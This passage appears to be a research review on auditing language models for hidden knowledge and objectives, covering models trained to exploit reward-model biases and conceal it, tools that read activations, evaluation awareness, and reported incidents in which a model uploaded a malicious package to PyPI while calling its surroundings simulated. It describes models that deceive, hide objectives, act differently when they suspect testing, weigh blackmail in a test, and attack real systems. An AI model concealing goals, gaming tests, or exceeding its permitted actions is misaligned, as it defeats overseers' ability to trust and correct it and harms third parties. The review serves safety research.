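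The instruction figures are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of the five guesses, and chance for gender is 50%. On direct questions, questioning did best in all three settings, although every method nearly failed on the word. On ordinary questions, internal methods clearly helped more than the exchange alone, but nobody measured whether questioning would have helped even more.

A model can refuse to reveal a secret word without thinking about it, so its activations during a refusal may contain no trace of the word. To give a hint, the model has to think about the word. An auditor who uses internal methods therefore has to choose questions that make the model think about the secret.

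The auditor would also have to know which internal method to trust. Descriptions of SAE features worked best for gender, at 87.0%, but scored only 26.3 on the instruction. Comparing activations with the model's vector for each token worked best on the instruction but reached only 57.9% on gender. The best questioning method in all three settings was to have the model complete text in the user's role instead of the assistant's. Questioning was sensitive to wording, however, and when the researchers tried ten wordings of a similar method on practice questions about gender, its success rate ranged from 45% to 88%.

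As a check, the auditor also received readings from the original model, which had no secret. These readings made the auditor's guesses about the word worse, so the gains in the table came from the secret rather than from having more text. The original model could already decode some Base64, and its readings did help slightly with the instruction.

In an earlier draft of the study, internal methods did better than questioning at revealing the secret word. The training data for that draft lacked the unrelated conversations that the researchers later added to avoid telltale traces in the activations. With those conversations included, questioning did better.

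### A hidden objective

In a harder test than finding a secret word, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective behind dozens of odd behaviours. Researchers at Anthropic had designed this kind of model for an earlier auditing game. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams in that game found the objective.

In the first stage of training, the model read invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of *reward models*, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

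The researchers based the auditor agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the earlier game. To win, the auditor had to discover the root cause of the audited model's habits, which is that the model knows they exploit errors in reward models. Finding a habit itself, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, was not enough.

| Access to training data | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% of audits succeeded with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and under 3% without one, even with other internal tools |
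| Documents from the first stage | Searching them worked well, and an NLA didn't help |
| Data from both stages | An NLA raised the success rate, and an SAE didn't |

Auditors that could search all the data did worse than those limited to the first-stage documents. The auditors with full access seem to have assumed that the fault lay in the second stage and looked mainly there. Those limited to the documents soon searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study.

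The success without training data matters more, because a real hidden motive may not come from any document. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA to the reply. The NLA described the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases. SAEs had features for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Both tools were trained only on general text, and an SAE has trouble learning a feature for a concept that rarely appears in its training data. The NLA already had the concept because it started as a copy of the suspect model, which had been trained on the documents.

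So the NLA might have detected chocolate in an activation and supplied the Oxford study from its own weights. The researchers' comparison of layers is some evidence against this. In a model given the same documents, an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Only an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned both. If the NLA had been supplying the study from its own weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

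The choice of layer also helped the auditors somewhat. The researchers picked that layer because earlier work on the original model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such earlier finding to guide the choice and could easily pick a layer where the motive is not readable.

NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditors found. The habits are visible in the model's answers, so an auditor can discover them through conversation alone after happening on the right subject. The NLA then helped auditors connect a habit to its cause.

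Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously. The researchers also extended the grading rules to count evidence from the model's internals towards a win, which is another reason for caution. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand to check the new rules. Most audits still failed, with a success rate of 12–15%. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, ten audits would give a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87^10), but someone would still have to decide which of the ten reports to believe.

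### Getting the model to report on itself

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave the suspect model a second, honest persona instead of training a separate decoder. The persona is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can switch on and off. It is off while the model answers the user, so it can't affect the answer. The researchers then switch it on, and the model writes a review of its answer that ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

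The training examples came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, both prompts might ask for feedback on an essay, but only one would tell the model to avoid upsetting the author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both prompts and both answers, then wrote the review that the persona should learn to give. Dietz and colleagues showed it the whole pair because a reviewer who saw only one answer wouldn't know what had influenced it. A persona trained on such a reviewer's work could succeed by imitating the reviewer, much like ARC's human simulator.

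The method was tested on a copy of the hidden-objective model based on Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the answers exploited one of the invented biases.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Persona with no training on related faults | 96.3% | 95.6% |
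| Persona reading the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% |

None of the persona's training examples contained the invented biases, yet many of its reviews described them and some named the Oxford study. When the researchers activated the persona in an empty conversation, it often listed the biases it had learned to exploit. The ordinary Llama model had never read about the biases, so its 46.1% is the share of answers that look suspicious even without that knowledge.

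The results are strong evidence that the model can state its hidden knowledge, but weaker evidence that the persona reads the internal state that produced a particular answer. In the best versions, the adapter is on while the model rereads the whole conversation, so the persona works from new activations. The version in the last row kept the original activations and did worse. The test with an empty conversation also shows that the persona can recall the biases from the weights, so it might recognise them in an answer that another model wrote. Giving it such answers would test this, and Dietz and colleagues suggest training future personas to detect answers written by another model.

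On Qwen3-14B, the persona was also more accurate than linear probes, scoring 90.6% compared with 81.0% on kinds of fault missing from training. It was bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them, possibly because a model can invent a number without representing it as false. An attacker who targeted the persona directly could also make it pass harmful answers after about four attempts on average.

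Unlike a persona, which has to be trained for each suspect model, an *introspection adapter* is trained once and then attached to many models derived from the same original. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one adapter to make each of them describe its own behaviour. When attached to the copy of the hidden-objective model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 when the researchers questioned the model without it. But the model never said that it was trying to please a reward model. The NLA found that motive but did not reveal more biases. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, which may be why it listed biases but missed the motive they shared.

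### Comparing tools across many models

An auditing tool might just happen to work well on one secret. AuditBench allows a broader comparison, across 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. In Sheshadri and colleagues' main experiment, an agent investigates each model using ordinary conversation and at most one extra tool. It then submits ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

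The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. With the three best tools, it succeeded 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% of the time. All three were questioning methods in which a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts for these methods itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

The effect of internal tools depended on whether the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents or conversations. It also depended on whether they had trained the model not to confess by showing it only good replies or by also penalising confessions.

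| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average change in success rate with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good replies only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Good replies only | About 0 |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

These averages cover five tools, and results varied widely between them. With one tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, the success rate was only 22.3%. The model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Activation oracles beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

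Internal tools sometimes helped a lot in individual cases. Some models are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An agent that could only talk to one of these models discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent was also given SAE features, those about government and regulation led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with an oracle and in 15 with the best questioning tools. Other models give Anthropic researchers only praise. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but one questioning tool raised its success to 14 or 15 runs.

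A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. For these models, SAEs revealed features for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The comparison therefore measures both what each tool can find and how well the agent's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses it, so a better investigator might get more from the internal tools.

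Introspection adapters did slightly better than any of these tools. Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses internal states. But AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best questioning tool, so the lead may be as small as one percentage point.

Some of the models may not be fair tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, so when a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, there may be little to find.

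Test results also depend on how readily a model reveals its secret. In *How to train your model organism (2026)*, which covers medical models with planted biases, questioning succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more, with a correlation of 0.79. Success on these models may be weak evidence that questioning would work on a model that conceals its secret well.

### The model organism lottery

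Differences between models in AuditBench might arise because some show their behaviour more strongly than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and removed most of the difference in strength by adjusting the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often.

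This produced 61 models. The researchers made another 96 by *distillation*, in which a fresh model is trained on the answers of a quirky one. They then used activation oracles to look for each quirk with prompts on unrelated subjects.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
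| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer in each pair it is shown. The version in the second row is the most realistic, because the researchers altered part of the model's normal training data instead of adding a separate stage at the end. This version was also among the hardest to read.

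Szablewski and colleagues suggest that texts written to plant a quirk have an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the activations. A distilled model learns the quirk only from another model's ordinary answers, so it doesn't acquire this mark. If so, an internal method that scores well on a typical planted secret may partly be detecting how the researchers planted it.

Mixing in unrelated data does not reliably solve this problem. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount made the quirk harder to find with an oracle in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated conversation, so their models may have fewer such marks, but these results don't establish that. Changing the order of the training examples had little effect, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the differences, though this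 was tested only for the cake beliefs.

The best way to hide a quirk also varied with the quirk, the tool and the original model. A ranking of tools on one set of models therefore may not hold on another. This applies to questioning too. AuditBench's best questioning tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models trained on documents, but no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing.

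The lottery study used small models with harmless quirks. It didn't compare internal methods with a determined questioner, so it doesn't show that questioning would have done better. But it undermines any claim that an internal method works when the only evidence is that it found one secret in one model. The study recommends testing every method on models trained in many ways and reporting how strongly each model shows its quirk.

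### Secrets that no researcher planted

A secret that arises in ordinary training differs from a planted one in at least two ways that make it harder to find. First, an auditor usually has no earlier version of the model without the secret, and Szablewski and colleagues' tools generally worked better when they could compare the two versions. Second, the secret may already be present when researchers train their tools. When Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on a model that already had a planted behaviour, the model described that behaviour in 8–10% of its replies, compared with 22–26% when they planted it after training the adapter.

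Some language models already conceal facts before researchers experiment on them. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 90 questions on such subjects. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they must have had at least some of the knowledge.

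The researchers can be less sure what the model knows than in tests with a planted secret. They collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of the uncensored model GPT-4.1 mini and had another model check them. A Qwen model that leaves out one of these facts may be hiding it or may never have learned it. The researchers also favoured questions that the Qwen models sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused, which probably made the knowledge easier to bring out.

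Several questioning methods that work on planted secrets also worked here. Text completion and showing the model examples of truthful answers increased the number of true statements, as did fine-tuning the model to be honest about unrelated subjects. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none of them eliminated false answers.

Asking the censored model whether its own answer was true detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate, and their advantage was that they needed less compute. Asking may have worked because these models had learned to give false answers about certain subjects but not to defend them when asked to check. The hidden-objective model had learned to deny what it was doing, and it never admitted to exploiting a bias when asked to review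 its own answers.

Casademunt and colleagues also knew which subjects the developers were likely to censor. Without that knowledge, an auditor would first have to find the subject, as the AuditBench agent had to discover that it should ask about AI regulation. Internal tools sometimes helped with that search, but only on models with planted secrets.

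## Reading whether a model believes it is being tested

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what a correct reading of it would be, but they have no such ground truth for *evaluation awareness*, a model's representation that it is being tested. This belief can change from one prompt to the next, and the model may never mention it. It also affects how every other test result should be interpreted, because a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested.

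Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it believes are real and in none that it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of a tester's conversations as tests, the tester will see misbehaviour in only 1% of all the test conversations. In real use, where it suspects a test 4% of the time, the rate will be 9.6%. A tester who could tell which conversations the model had recognised as tests could exclude them and find the 10% rate in the rest.

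*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that a model might behave differently in tests to improve its chances of deployment or to avoid further training that would change it. The evidence on how much awareness of being tested affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on open models' answers. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

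### Moving the belief and watching the reading

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But when a natural language autoencoder (NLA) put its activations into words, the description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

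Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check the NLA readings against what Opus 4.6 believed, so they changed the conditions in ways that should make it more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and checked whether the readings changed in the same direction.

For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and got an NLA description at each one. An automated grader looked for descriptions that referred to a test, and one was enough for the transcript to count as aware. The grader had to ignore descriptions that only covered a task's format or subject. On a programming benchmark, for example, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

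Even a small error rate adds up over 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random, it would flag 78% of transcripts (1 − 0.97^50). The results for real use show that the false alarm rate must be much lower than 3%.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. In 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, Claude Code, the method flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. The 4% rate for real use is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from real use.

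For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and those on a similar control prompt. They added or subtracted a small multiple of this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it. They also examined nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness even before steering. On the other three, stronger steering away from awareness steadily reduced both the NLA measure and spoken awareness.

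Finally, they asked Claude to make the user prompts in eleven evaluations more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four it was. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Steering is the weakest of these checks. It adds a signal for "being tested" to the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA's readings could reflect that signal regardless of what the model believed. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem, but they also look less like exam questions, so an NLA that detected only exam format would give lower readings too. The results are good evidence that the readings respond to whatever makes a conversation look like a test, and somewhat weaker evidence that they track whether the model believes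 it is being tested.

### Why the reading is not a degree of belief

On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than spoken awareness. This is partly because the responses were thousands of tokens long and the model mentioned its suspicion only briefly, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the spoken suspicion didn't mention it. Since the NLA missed awareness that the model had put into words, it probably misses some unspoken awareness too.

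The percentages also depend on how many tokens are sampled, which is an arbitrary choice. Suppose each description has a 1% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. Sampling 10 tokens would flag 10% of transcripts, sampling 50 would flag 39%, and sampling 200 would flag 87%, though the model's beliefs are the same. A reading of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

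### Asking the model afterwards

A tester can ask the model whether the conversation was a test. This requires only black-box access, and it can reveal awareness that didn't appear in the model's unprompted output. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two versions of Claude this way.

| Model | Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | Mentioned being evaluated spontaneously |
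|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

A developer who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen, but the answers suggest that the newer model was much better at recognising tests.

A model's answers about whether it is being tested don't show what it believed during the conversation, because the question may lead it to combine clues that it had not put together while working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA has less opportunity to do this because it receives only one activation at a time. They also object that a deceptive model could lie about its suspicions. NLA training rewards a complete description of the activation, so the NLA might reveal a belief that the subject model would deny. Neither argument rules out confabulation, in which an NLA describes a suspicion the model never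 had.

### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

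The assessment used NLAs and a *template lens* to investigate what Mythos 5 believed. The template lens measures how much an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions, but at 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

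The NLA figure is hard to interpret because, unlike the template-lens figure, it has no matched control. Some of the NLA's descriptions may also reflect the input rather than a belief. For example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout page, while the NLA described a real Stripe page with a "Pay US$1.00" button. The page was real, so the description could be accurate whatever Mythos 5 believed.

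Anthropic placed more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the answers varied with when the researchers asked and how they framed the question. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but almost none did by the time it published the package. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

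The researchers also showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions came with reasoning that clearly identified the systems as real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but this doesn't establish that it secretly did so at the time. Anthropic thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

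What Mythos 5 said about its surroundings also had surprisingly little effect on its actions. The researchers edited the transcript at the point where it was about to commit to the upload, making the internet look more real. It then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when a tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

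UK AISI had a similar incident with the same model in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replications, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. This lets evaluators act on a bad result without first establishing what the model believed.

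### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To score internal readings, researchers need to know which prompts a model has recognised as tests. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues reported a model organism built for this purpose. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its reply whenever it believes it is being evaluated, without discussing the evaluation in words.

In the first of two training stages, the model read 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models use the symbol this way. The researchers could then tell the model in the system prompt that it was an X100. After this stage it used the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. For the second stage, another model removed that reasoning from sample transcripts. The researchers trained their model to imitate the edited transcripts and to prefer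 them to the originals, while keeping the § in replies to test prompts.

The trained model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and in 14.8% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the system prompt said this was an evaluation. When the prompt said it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset reported. The model seldom mentioned tests in its reasoning, except on some question-and-answer benchmarks, where it identified up to 20% of prompts as test questions.

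Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict from the activations whether the § symbol would appear. They used ten linear probes and asked activation oracles whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They also used the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an activation is likely to lead to later in the network, and measured how strongly it pointed to words about evaluation. They built all these tools on the original Qwen model so that the tools couldn't learn what § meant. The table shows how the best version of each method performed just before the model began to reason.

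| Dataset (AUROC) | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method worked reliably on all four datasets, and on Triggers all three were close to chance. The BBH scores mean little, because the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The scores in the table may also be too high, since they come from the versions that did best on these same datasets. The oracle's training seems to have added little. When the researchers gave the activations to the original model without that training, the best version had a median of 0.58.

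Some of the failures may be due to the label. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had described as test questions (correlation 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected that someone was evaluating its behaviour (−0.09). If a harmful request made the model suspicious but it didn't use the symbol, a probe that correctly detected the suspicion would be scored as wrong. The symbol was also rare on tool-use tasks, even when the prompt said that they were evaluations. The model organism is therefore a better test of whether a method can detect recognition of exam-style questions than of whether it can detect suspicion in something like the blackmail scenario.

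Donnelly and colleagues did not test an NLA, so their results don't contradict those for Opus 4.6. But the methods they tested failed to detect even a belief based on conspicuous clues, and nobody has yet scored NLA readings of evaluation awareness against a comparable label.

### Suspicion in current models

One AI model often monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, but this can miss a suspicion of being tested that the monitored model never states. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, draws on the institute's pre-release testing of models and warns that such monitoring is becoming less reliable. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster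 than expected.

Anthropic now tries to measure whether awareness affects what a model does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. In a critique of the results, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures:

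| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures exclude transcripts in which the readings showed awareness but did not link it to the model's actions. They also rely on a judge's interpretation of the readings, so they don't prove that awareness caused the choices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

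The critique's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test could get the same awareness score as one that complies because it assumes nobody will be hurt. The first would make the audit's results too reassuring, and the second would make them too alarming. Anthropic could estimate the effect by repeating an audit while steering the model away from awareness and counting how often it misbehaves, with random steering of the same strength as a control.
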